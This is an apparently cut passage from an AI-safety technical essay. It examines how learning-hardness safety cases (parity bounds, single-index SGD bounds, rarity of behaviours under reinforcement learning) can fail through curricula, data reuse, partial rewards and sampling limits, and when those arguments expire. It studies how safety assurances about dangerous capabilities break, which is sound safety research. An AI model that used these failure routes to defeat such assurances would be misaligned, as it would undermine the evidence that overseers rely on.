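3. An average over b examples is accurate to about 1/√b, so a tolerance of τ takes about 1/τ² examples per update. Training costs about 6 FLOP per weight per example.

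Multiplying these gives

L ≈ 6 × N × U × b = 6 × ½τ²D × 1/τ² = 3D

The tolerance cancels out of the total compute, because a developer who uses bigger batches gets more accurate gradients and needs fewer updates, but each update takes proportionally more compute. Likewise, a larger network makes more queries per update, and each query takes compute. Edelman and colleagues describe the bound as a frontier along which a developer can trade data, model size, training time and luck for one another, and they treat model size, iterations and restarts together as one FLOP budget.

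The result is a heuristic mainly because the noise in real training differs from the noise in the theorem. The theorem allows the error in each gradient to take whatever value within ±τ best hides the secret. Sampling error in a real run is random, so a correlation far below τ still shifts the average slightly, and many such shifts can add up. Real training could therefore take less compute than 3D.

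Reyzin describes a version of the bound for honest sampling noise, in which the learner needs a total number of examples at least proportional to D. The scaling is the same, but this version draws fresh examples for every query, whereas a training run uses one batch for all its weights. Abbe and colleagues found that SGD is no stronger than an SQ method under a condition that amounts to rounding error exceeding sampling error. For a batch of a million examples and n = 1,000, that means keeping gradients to about 8 bits. With finer gradients, 3D is an unproved estimate of scale.

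The other inputs are also open to argument. The factor of 6 assumes a network that reads the whole string at once. A transformer that reads it as 1,000 separate tokens would use about 1,000 times as much compute per example, but L is supposed to be a minimum, so it should be based on the design that needs less compute. A network that activates only some of its weights for each example might need even less.

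The chance that a run learns the secret by luck matters more for a safety case. With δ = 1, the calculation gives the compute needed to learn the secret reliably. A developer who wants to rule out even a 1% chance that the run learned it has to use δ = 0.01, which reduces the margin by 2 OOM.

### The date for n = 1,000 and k = 14

The largest known training budget is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone who reads the n^k in a paper's abstract as FLOP gets 1,000¹⁴ = 10⁴². The margin would be 15.3 orders of magnitude, and with budgets growing fivefold a year, the argument would last 22 years, until late 2048.

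Counting the subsets instead gives a margin of 4.8 OOM, since 3D is 3.1 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a shelf life of 6.9 years, which ends in late 2033. If an undisclosed run is already ten times larger than the largest known one, the shelf life falls to 5.4 years. Ruling out even a 1% chance of success shortens it to 4.0 years on the published budget.

The two dates are 15 years apart almost entirely because of a constant factor of about 14!, or 87 billion. The expression n^k counts ordered lists of 14 secret bits, but their order doesn't affect the parity, so it counts each subset about 14! times. Asymptotic notation ignores this factor. Barak and colleagues also give a looser bound on the compute needed for gradient training, n^Ω(k), which leaves an unknown constant in the exponent. If that constant were one half, training would take 10²¹ FLOP and the argument would already have failed.

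In a recent paper, Singh and colleagues prove that, for networks starting from nonnegative weights, the number of distinct neurons times the number of fresh examples must reach about n^(k−1), and they give a construction that nearly matches this bound. Each neuron has n incoming weights, so the number of weights times the number of examples must reach about n^k, which agrees with the count of subsets. But their notation hides factors that depend on k, so this result also can't be used to calculate a date for k = 14.

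The table below shows how the date changes with the size of the secret. Because the bound is proved, the calculation includes only fivefold yearly growth in budgets from December 2026. In the last two rows, the secret can be any subset of the n bits, of any size, so D = 2ⁿ.

| Secret | Candidates (D) | Cost (3D), FLOP | Margin, OOM | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 bits | 2.6 × 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²³ | −2.8 | already expired |
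| 12 of 1,000 bits | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 | mid-2028 |
| 14 of 1,000 bits | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 3.1 × 10³¹ | 4.8 | late 2033 |
| 16 of 1,000 bits | 4.2 × 10³⁴ | 1.3 × 10³⁵ | 8.4 | end of 2038 |
| Any subset of 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0 × 10³⁹ | 12.3 | mid-2044 |
| Any subset of 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 50.8 | about 2099 |

The argument for 10 secret bits had expired by 2023, when GPT-4's training used about 27 times the 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP in the table. This doesn't mean GPT-4 learned such a parity. The careless reading, 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ FLOP, would still give a margin of 3.3 OOM, with nearly five years remaining.

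Near k = 14, each further secret bit adds about 1.8 orders of magnitude to the compute required, or 2.6 years. Doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about six years. When the secret can be any subset, the compute required doubles with every bit of input, so compute that grows fivefold a year covers only 2.3 more bits each year. Going from 128 to 256 bits adds 55 years. A designer who can choose the task would therefore gain far more time by letting the secret be any subset than by adding irrelevant bits around a small one.

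### Methods that the bound doesn't cover

These dates all assume the learner uses only noisy averages. A learner that works with individual examples can solve the same task almost immediately.

Each example is a linear equation. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it doesn't. The label then shows whether the sum of sᵢxᵢ over all the bits is odd or even. About 1,000 independent examples give 1,000 equations for 1,000 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard schoolbook method, solves them in about n³ = 10⁹ steps, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The method needs about 22 OOM less compute than 3D because it adds pairs of examples to cancel bits, which can't be done with averages.

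Random errors in the labels break this method, since adding equations also adds their errors. Researchers widely believe that every algorithm needs a lot of compute to learn sparse parities from noisy labels, but nobody has proved it, so an argument based on noisy parities depends on a hardness assumption. That assumption also has to allow for known shortcuts. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives a method that efficiently learns some noisy parities that no efficient SQ method can. According to Reyzin, it takes 2^O(n/log n) steps when the secret can be any subset of n bits. If the hidden constant were 1, a secret in 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰ steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. If each step is one FLOP, the shelf life would fall from almost four centuries to about five years.

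Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a training run can do Gaussian elimination, even though it only follows gradients. For any learning problem that some efficient algorithm solves from examples, including parities, they construct a network and starting weights from which SGD, taking one example at a time, solves it too. The starting weights don't depend on the secret, and the construction tolerates some noise in the gradients.

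Nobody trains networks with this construction in practice. *On the non-universality of deep learning* describes it as a carefully crafted architecture with modules for memory and computation. Still, anyone who uses the parity bound in a safety case has to show that the training run met the bound's conditions on batch size and precision.

### Learning a parity from written steps

A more practical way around the bound is to show the model the intermediate steps of the calculation in each example, as well as the label. The first step is the value of the first secret bit, the second is the parity of the first two, and so on until the last step equals the label. Because each step combines the previous result with one more bit, the model has to find one position among 1,000, fourteen times, instead of one subset among 10³¹.

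Kim and Suzuki showed in 2024 that transformers can learn parities efficiently from such steps, but their trained model still had to write the steps out. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, first published in June) removed that requirement. Training begins with the full steps and then drops them one at a time, starting with the earliest. After the first phase, the model can produce the first secret bit directly from the input. In the second phase, it learns to produce the parity of the first two secret bits directly, which only requires adding one bit to what it already computes. After k phases, it outputs the label without writing any intermediate steps.

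Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified one-layer transformer, with high probability and on every possible input. The number of updates per phase is proportional to n, and the batch size to n³ times a logarithm. With the unspecified constants set to 1, a rough estimate for the whole procedure is 10¹⁸ FLOP for n = 1,000 and k = 14, which is 13 OOM below 3D. The bound was supposed to hold until 2033, but a different training recipe avoids it using a tiny fraction of today's largest budget.

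The theorem relies on a nonlinearity that the researchers designed for parities, so it is weak evidence about networks in general. In their experiments, though, an ordinary two-layer network learned a parity of 12 secret bits out of 25, with 10% of the labels wrong, when they supplied the intermediate results as hints and gradually removed them. Training on the labels alone failed. Mixing all the stages from the start also worked, so a developer could produce the effect without planning a curriculum, by using data in which some solutions show more steps than others. On related tasks, models trained this way often did worse on inputs unlike those in training.

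Whoever writes a worked solution must already know the secret, so this route can't teach a model a secret that no one knows and no data reveals. The safety argument therefore depends on whether the training data contains the intermediate steps of the dangerous behaviour, and for planning or persuasion it very likely does.

In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a parity of 10 secret bits out of 20, using only the answers and no written steps. At first only one input bit varied, and each later stage let one more vary. After every stage, the model received an extra internal "thought", a list of numbers carried over from its own earlier computation. Its accuracy stayed close to perfect through all 20 stages. Without the extra thoughts, the same sequence of tasks gave steadily worse results as the parity grew. Training on the full task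 from the beginning never did better than guessing, although there were only 184,756 possible sets of secret bits.

The bound assumes that the switches are set at random. Someone who can choose the settings doesn't need a network, because flipping each of the 1,000 switches once and watching the bulb reveals the secret. The bound therefore gives no assurance about a system that can run its own experiments on whatever holds the secret.

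Written steps don't always make learning easy. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a different class of functions that is easy to learn from one source's reasoning steps. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that the class can become hard to learn again when the steps come from two sources that reason differently, even if every step is correct. This only weakly supports a safety argument, because the paper also shows that a small, well-filtered set of steps from a single source can be enough, and developers already put a lot of work into that kind of filtering.

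A pretrained language model may not need any of these methods. Vaintrob's essay *The subset parity learning problem* explains the impossibility result, then warns against concluding that language models are weak at mathematics. The theorem concerns a model that learns the secret through gradient updates on labelled examples. A model that has read many mathematical texts might instead recognise the examples as a system of linear equations and solve it by reasoning. It would need to have learned some algebra in training, but not this particular secret. A developer could still argue that the model's weights don't contain a given random secret, but the bound would not show that the model couldn't work the secret out from two thousand labelled examples.

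## Reused training data: a bound that failed without more compute

The parity bound stops applying when the training data includes worked steps. Using each training example twice is a smaller change and doesn't require a bigger computer, but it was enough to make another well-known bound on gradient training stop applying.

### One hidden direction

In a single-index task, each input x is a list of d independent random numbers that follow a bell curve. The label depends on only one combination of them:

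z = θ·x, y = f(z)

Here θ is a secret unit vector and f is a fixed function. The learner has to find θ from many pairs of x and y. About d examples contain enough information to determine θ, so the hard part is again the search.

A randomly chosen direction is almost at right angles to θ. Its overlap with θ (the cosine of the angle between them) is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. Training starts from there, and the shape of f determines how strongly the gradient points towards θ. To measure this, theorists compare f with the Hermite polynomials:

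He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, …

These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z follows a bell curve. The information exponent p is the index of the first one that correlates with f. For example, p is 1 for f(z) = z, 2 for z², and 4 for He₄.

When the overlap is m, the average gradient's component along θ is proportional to m^(p−1), which is about 10⁻⁶ for p = 4 and m = 0.01. The gradient from a single example varies by about 1 in the same direction, and averaging over n examples reduces this variation to 1/√n. Detecting a signal of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about 10¹² examples, which is d³.

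Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved this estimate in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. When p is at least 3, SGD that sees each example once needs about d^(p−1) examples, and that many is enough, up to logarithmic factors. It uses almost all of them to reach a weak overlap with θ, then needs only about d more to estimate θ closely.

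That theorem limits the step size and keeps the weights at a fixed length. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved essentially the same minimum for standard SGD on a broad set of models. Their framework also covers deep networks. Their proof adds no artificial noise to the gradients, so it avoids a weak point of the parity bound. The result would be close to ideal for a safety argument, except that it requires every update to use a fresh example.

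### What happens when an example comes back

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with one neuron that computes σ(w·x). Its weights w start at zero, the learning rate is η, and σ′ is the slope of σ.

1. The first update adds ησ′(0)·y·x to the weights. If p is above 1, the average of y·x has no component along θ, so the weights have learned nothing about the hidden direction.
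2. The update has still changed how the neuron responds to this particular x. The value of w·x is now ησ′(0)·y·|x|², and |x|² is about d. If η is about 1/d, this value is a constant c times the label.
3. The second update on the same example adds η·y·σ′(cy)·x. The label now enters through y·σ′(cy), which is a nonlinear function of y and usually contains terms such as y² and y³.

A fresh example would not have this effect. Its product with the old x is only about √d in size, so at d = 10,000 the neuron's response would be about 100 times weaker. The response would also reflect the old example's label.

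The nonlinear terms help because y² can correlate with z² even when the label y does not. This happens when f is He₄, because values of z far from zero give very large labels. Squaring the label then lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. For any polynomial f that isn't even (f(−z) differs from f(z) for some z), some power of the label lowers the exponent to 1.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, call this "hidden progress". Checking the weights after the first update would show no overlap with θ, although they already contain what the second update uses.

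### Three results in 2024

Dandi and colleagues trained a model on He₃ with d = 5,000 and a batch of 15,000 examples. The model learned the hidden direction after two updates on the same batch, but learned nothing when each update used a new batch. For even functions such as He₄, no fixed number of updates was enough with batches of that order. The paper also disproved a 2023 conjecture by Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz that reuse could lower the requirement to d^(p/2) at best.

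Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, processed one example at a time, using each twice in a row. They proved that this method finds a useful overlap for every polynomial f, with on the order of d examples if f isn't even and d·log²(d) if it is.

Lee and colleagues proved that a network can go on from there to reach a low error, again with about d examples times logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a specialised procedure that trains the two layers separately and chooses the neurons' activation functions to suit the task. They also trained a more ordinary network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on He₃. Repeated training on one fixed set reached a low error with roughly d examples, while single-pass SGD had not even found the direction after about d² examples.

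### Eleven years lost at once

With d = 10,000 and p = 4, the single-pass requirement is 10¹² examples. If f is a polynomial that isn't even, such as He₄ + He₅, reuse lowers this to about 10⁴ examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The saving is close to 8 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 11 years of compute budgets growing fivefold a year. If f is He₄, the log²(d) factor is about 85, so the saving is 6 orders of magnitude, or nearly 9 years of growth. Using each example twice doubles the compute per example, so the saving in FLOP is almost as large.

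This task was always within reach, though. A single neuron with 10,000 weights needs about 6 × 10⁴ FLOP per example, so even single-pass training requires only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A task would need a higher exponent to have looked safe.

Suppose a developer had made the argument for He₈ at the end of 2023, with d still at 10,000. The single-pass requirement is d⁷ = 10²⁸ examples, or 6 × 10³² FLOP. That is 7.5 OOM more than GPT-4's budget of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer would have expected the argument to hold until 2034. By June 2024, the published methods needed about 10¹¹ FLOP, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can grow exponentially with the polynomial's degree, but they would have to exceed 10¹⁴ to put the task beyond GPT-4's budget again.

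An argument calculated to last more than ten years would have lasted about six months, because the theorem behind it didn't apply to training that repeats data. The theorem itself was correct throughout, and Barzilai and Shamir have since strengthened it.

### What remains hard

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) replaced p with the generative exponent p*, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. They proved that every efficient SQ method, which sees only noisy averages, needs at least about d^(p*/2) examples. The older bound covered only averages of the label itself times a function of the input, which is all that the gradient of a squared error uses on fresh data.

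This bound gives little protection for polynomials, since p* is at most 2 for all of them. Other functions are harder. For f(z) = z²·exp(−z²), both exponents are 4. Among inputs that share a label, z² averages exactly 1, as it does across the whole population, so no function of the label correlates with z².

The single-pass figure was too high even here. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a gradient-based method that trains a two-layer network with about d^(p*/2) examples, and their experiments on this function agree with d². At d = 10,000, the requirement falls from 10¹² examples to 10⁸, which cuts the safety margin by 4 OOM, or 5.7 years. No efficient SQ method can use many fewer examples.

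The result also depends on θ having no special structure. If only k of its d coordinates are nonzero, and k is well below √d, about k^(p*) examples are enough. With k = 10, that is 10⁴ examples instead of 10⁸.

Label noise can help the defender. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that heavy noise can keep a task hard even when its generative exponent is low.

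Reuse doesn't threaten the parity bound in this way. A parity label has only two values, so any function of it is just the label rescaled and shifted, and transforming it reveals nothing new. Arnaboldi and colleagues likewise found that sparse parities stay hard when SGD repeats its data.

### How far this applies to ordinary training

The 2024 proofs show that the single-pass bound can't rule out a frontier run learning a given hidden function. They concern small networks and Gaussian inputs, so they don't show that such a run would learn it. Later work has made it clearer which details of training matter.

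The benefit of reuse also depends on the learning rate. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) showed that reuse helps only if the first of the two steps is large enough. For d = 10,000 and p = 4, its formulas give the full saving at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁴ and none below about 10⁻¹⁰, again ignoring constants. The paper also avoids the bound with a method that updates the output layer first and then the inner layer on the same example. For He₃, this lowers the requirement from d² to almost d without reusing any example in a later round.

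The choice of loss (the measure of error) also matters. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that a modified loss gives the two-pass gain in a single pass. Ben Arous and colleagues define the information exponent from the average loss, so a developer who changes the loss has to recalculate p. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, not squared error.

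Passes over the data beyond the second may add little. For a capped version of z², Kovačević and colleagues proved that using the whole dataset at every step removes a factor of log(d), which is about 9 at d = 10,000. For plain z² with one common loss, they found no gain.

A developer can also reuse data without planning to. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same effect when an example returns in a later pass through the data. They also note that some optimisers, including Lookahead and sharpness-aware minimisation, take several gradient steps on the same data by design. Dandi and colleagues expect near-duplicates to act like repeats, so a run that makes one pass through a large web collection may still not be single-pass as the theorem defines it.

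Little evidence shows how often frontier runs repeat their data. Kovačević and colleagues cite recent comparisons of single-epoch and multi-epoch pretraining, which researchers are making because new text for training language models is running short. This suggests that repetition is a realistic option, but it doesn't show how many times any particular run repeats its data, so a safety argument has to rely on the developer for that number.

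Training after release raises the same problem. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) analyses a transformer that updates some of its weights on examples of a new task. The number of pretraining examples it needs depends on the information exponent, but the number it needs at test time depends on the generative exponent, which may be much lower.

### The conditions to record

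An argument based on the single-pass bound should list every training condition that the bound assumes, next to the evidence that the run met it:

| Condition | What the bound assumes | What can break it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reuse | Every example is new | Extra epochs, duplicates, near-duplicates | Passes per data source, deduplication results |
| Data order | Independent random draws | A curriculum, or related examples grouped together | Sampling code and data schedule |
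| Loss | The loss used to calculate p | A loss with a lower exponent | Loss in each training stage |
| Optimiser | One gradient step per example, on all layers together | Repeated steps, or layers updated in turn | Optimiser code and settings |
| Learning rate | A limited step size | Steps large enough to store the label | Full learning-rate schedule |
| Batch size | One example per update | Large batches that return | Batch size and how batches form |
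| Inputs and target | Bell-curve inputs, no structure in θ | A target that uses few coordinates | Statistics of the real data |
| Starting weights | Almost no overlap with θ | A pretrained or distilled model | Origin of the starting weights |
| Later training | None | Fine-tuning or test-time updates | Deployment and access terms |

Some of these conditions are stricter than others. Barzilai and Shamir prove their result for one example per update, but they expect the total number of examples needed to stay the same with larger batches of fresh examples. The bound can hold even when data repeats, if the learning rate is very small. Starting from a pretrained model is a more serious problem, because the bound mostly measures how much training the initial search takes, and a model that already overlaps with θ doesn't need that search.

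Someone with access to the code and logs has to check how the model was trained, because a published training recipe may leave out restarts, repeated data sources or a late change of optimiser. If they can't establish that the examples were fresh, the calculation shouldn't use the single-pass figure of d^(p−1). The developer can use d^(p*/2) instead, provided that the run still counts as an SQ method, but for a polynomial target that usually leaves no margin.

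## Rare behaviours in reinforcement learning

Developers train language models on labelled examples and also by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts at a task and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. It can reward only what the model tries, because nobody shows the model what to do. A learning-hardness argument for this stage therefore rests on the claim that the dangerous behaviour is too rare in the model's attempts for training to reward it. The natural unit for measuring this hardness is the number of attempts.

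Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out how this works in a common method called GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at one prompt, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. Each attempt then gets a weight, its advantage:

A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13, so a single lucky attempt strongly influences training.

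### The chance of at least one occurrence

Suppose each attempt shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N attempts show it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The first occurrence takes 1/p attempts on average, so L = 1/p, B = N and the margin is log₁₀(1/(pN)). With p = 10⁻¹² and N = 10⁹, the margin is 3 OOM. But the chance of an occurrence is then already about pN, or one in a thousand. The table shows what happens if the number of attempts per run grows fivefold a year:

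| Date | Attempts per run | Margin, OOM | Chance of an occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1 × 10⁹ | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| December 2027 | 5 × 10⁹ | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| December 2028 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| December 2029 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 | 12% |
| December 2030 | 6.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.2 | 46% |
| Spring 2031 | 1 × 10¹² | 0 | 63% |

The formula T = m/s gives 4.3 years, but the argument becomes weak well before then. As with the parity bound, accepting a chance of at most δ reduces the margin by log₁₀(1/δ). For δ = 1%, that leaves 1 OOM, which lasts 17 months. For δ = 0.01%, the argument has already failed. The chances also add up across runs, so ten such runs in December 2026 would have a combined chance of 1%.

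When a behaviour occurs during training, the model learns it only if the reward also favours it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO strengthens a feature when it is more common in successful than in failed attempts at the same prompt. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, trains on the full text of every successful attempt, including any bad step that didn't contribute to the success, so a harmful habit could spread without ever helping.

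### Exploration cost and coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a version of the 1/p rule. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the target policy (the behaviour that training aims for) makes any response more likely than the base model does. If the target always gives one particular response and the base model gives it with probability p, C is 1/p. They proved that the number of responses a learner must sample is at least on the order of

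min(C, e^(R/β))

unless it collects rewards for a constant fraction of all possible responses. R is the range of the reward, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model.

The penalty limits how much more likely the best policy under it can make any response. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is a factor of about 5 × 10⁸, so a behaviour that starts at a probability of 10⁻¹² could reach only about 0.05%, however long training runs. This limit stays the same as compute budgets grow, but it disappears if the developer drops the penalty or starts measuring it from a newer model.

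The theorem covers methods that can only sample whole responses, and a simplified model in which training adjusts weights on fixed features. It bounds the number of responses sampled, not the number scored. Foster and colleagues describe an exploration method that needs few scores even when coverage is poor. A safety case should therefore count every response the developer generates, whether or not it is scored.

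*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a similar simplified model with a more practical training method. If the base model gives the right response with probability α, the number of scored attempts needed grows as 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. For example, a response made up of forty two-way choices has 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes, or about 10¹².

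Other ways of exploring can lower L. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that deliberately seeking varied responses worked better than random sampling for most combinations of model and task. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) argues that the limit set by what a model reaches on its own applies to learners that must start every response from the beginning, so it does not cover learners that can restart from a chosen point partway through.

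### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviours more frequent. If it does, a developer could check for dangerous behaviours by sampling the base model many times.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24,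 so lucky guesses don't explain much of the base models' lead.

Later studies found similar patterns. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts at each problem solved all 29 of the problems that training had apparently taught it to solve. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write most of each solution and inserted the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the trained model's improvement on 120 competition problems.

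Abdulsalam and colleagues provide some of the clearest opposing evidence. They trained a model from scratch on an artificial language in which a computer can check every step, so they knew exactly what the model had seen. Step-by-step solutions to the 32 hardest problems were too long for the model's output limit, and the base model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several steps into one valid shortcut, although its earlier training data showed only single steps.

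The two hardest levels did not appear in the reinforcement learning. The model learned shortcuts on easier problems and applied them to harder ones. So a behaviour that training cannot reward directly, because the model never tries it, may still emerge from rewards for something easier. This weakens the basic argument more than any error in estimating p.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) explains the disagreement by separating whether the base model ever produces a complete solution from whether it can do each step alone. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations. All three performed the single operations almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning left two models at zero and raised the third to 48%. Before reinforcement learning, the third model had solved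 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect of the starting probability more directly. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation and estimated the probability from 10,000 samples before and after:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
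| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These were short runs on small models, so the point at which learning stalls would differ in a frontier run. The amplification view is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a test with 1,024 attempts will usually miss a behaviour that appears once in a million attempts, but a training run of 10⁹ attempts would produce it about a thousand times.

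### Partial rewards and curricula

The 1/p rule assumes that training rewards only the complete behaviour. Suppose a behaviour takes ten steps, and the model gets each right one time in ten. It completes the whole sequence once in 10¹⁰ attempts. If training rewards each step separately and the model masters each one before moving on, every step takes about 10 attempts and the total is about 100. That is 8 OOM fewer attempts, equivalent to more than 11 years of compute growing fivefold each year. Real training needs more than one success per step, which raises both totals.

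In general, when only the end of the sequence is rewarded, the number of attempts needed is the product of the numbers needed for each step. Rewarding every step reduces this to their sum, so the rarest step matters most. If one of the ten steps had a chance of one in a million, rewarding every step would still take about a million attempts, compared with 10¹⁵ for the full sequence. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar exponential reduction for a simplified transformer, provided that no stage is too much harder than the others.

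Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, built a curriculum from worked solutions. At first the model gets nearly the whole solution and has to write only the end. As it succeeds more often, it gets less of the solution. In one test, the model had to write a chain of 16 linked parity steps, which random guessing would get entirely right about once in 65,536 attempts. It learned the task in under 700 iterations. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the same 1,024 examples learned only the output format.

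The same curriculum helped with school mathematics problems joined in pairs to make longer tasks. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 49.2% with the curriculum. Fine-tuning on the solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning gave 42.7%, so most of the improvement came from having worked solutions. The curriculum added nothing when the model could already solve most of its training problems.

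Cai and colleagues used much less help. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts and gave it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them before returning to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

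Partial rewards can improve a model's performance even when the training data contains no worked solutions. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while adding a reward for each of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviours with vanishing initial probability, but the model's initial success rate of 3.9% was not vanishingly small. When they suppressed the right answer to about 0% before this training, the rate stayed at about 0% under both kinds of reward, although the model did relearn some intermediate results.

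A developer is unlikely to reward the steps of a dangerous behaviour on purpose, but ordinary tasks may reward them one at a time. To use 1/p in a safety case, the developer would have to list the likely steps and check whether any training task rewards them. If any task does, 1/p is no longer a safe estimate of L. The model may still never combine the steps, as happened with two of Qu's models.

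### Estimating very small probabilities

The value of p is specific to one model, one set of prompts and one way of sampling. Clay's table shows that larger or newer models don't necessarily have a higher p. A little extra training can change p greatly. After training on 300 examples of combined operations, one of Qu's models went from no successes in 9,600 attempts to a 75% success rate. That is an increase of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, equivalent to nearly five years of compute growing fivefold a year. Zhang and colleagues raised a base model's success rate from 10.0% to 13.2% just by making every answer begin with "Alright". A developer therefore has to measure p again for every base model, and preferably at several points during the training run, because training changes it.

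The obvious way to estimate p is to sample the model and count how often the behaviour occurs. If n independent attempts show no occurrence, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. But p can be below that bound and still be high enough for reinforcement learning to work. Qu's third model had no successes in 9,600 test attempts, so p was probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. If each of the six training prompts it solved produced one success, p on the training prompts was about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which was enough for reinforcement learning to work.

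This method requires too many test attempts to be practical for a safety argument. To show that the behaviour has at most a chance δ of occurring in a run of N attempts, the developer needs about 3N/δ test attempts. For N = 10⁹ and δ = 0.1%, that is 3 × 10¹², or 3,000 times as many as in the run itself.

Testers can estimate the probability of a rare behaviour with fewer attempts by breaking it into stages. They sample the first stage, continue from the attempts that succeed, and multiply the success rates of all the stages. With ten stages, a one-in-ten success rate at each, and 1,000 attempts per stage, they can estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to within about 30% using 10,000 attempts in total. Qu proposes a related test that gives the model the first part of a known solution and measures how often the model completes it.

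A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so testers can calculate the exact probability of a given text without sampling it. A text of 100 tokens that average 76% each has a probability of about 10⁻¹². Testers can also sample from a modified model that shows the behaviour more often, then correct each result for the difference in probability between the two models.

All of these methods take less compute than plain sampling, but they can miss routes to the behaviour that the testers didn't consider. They then underestimate p and overestimate the margin, which makes the safety case look stronger than it is. Plain sampling doesn't depend on knowing the routes, but it can't measure values of p as small as 10⁻¹², so a value that small in a safety case is an estimate that depends on a model of how the behaviour arises.

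### Growth in reinforcement learning

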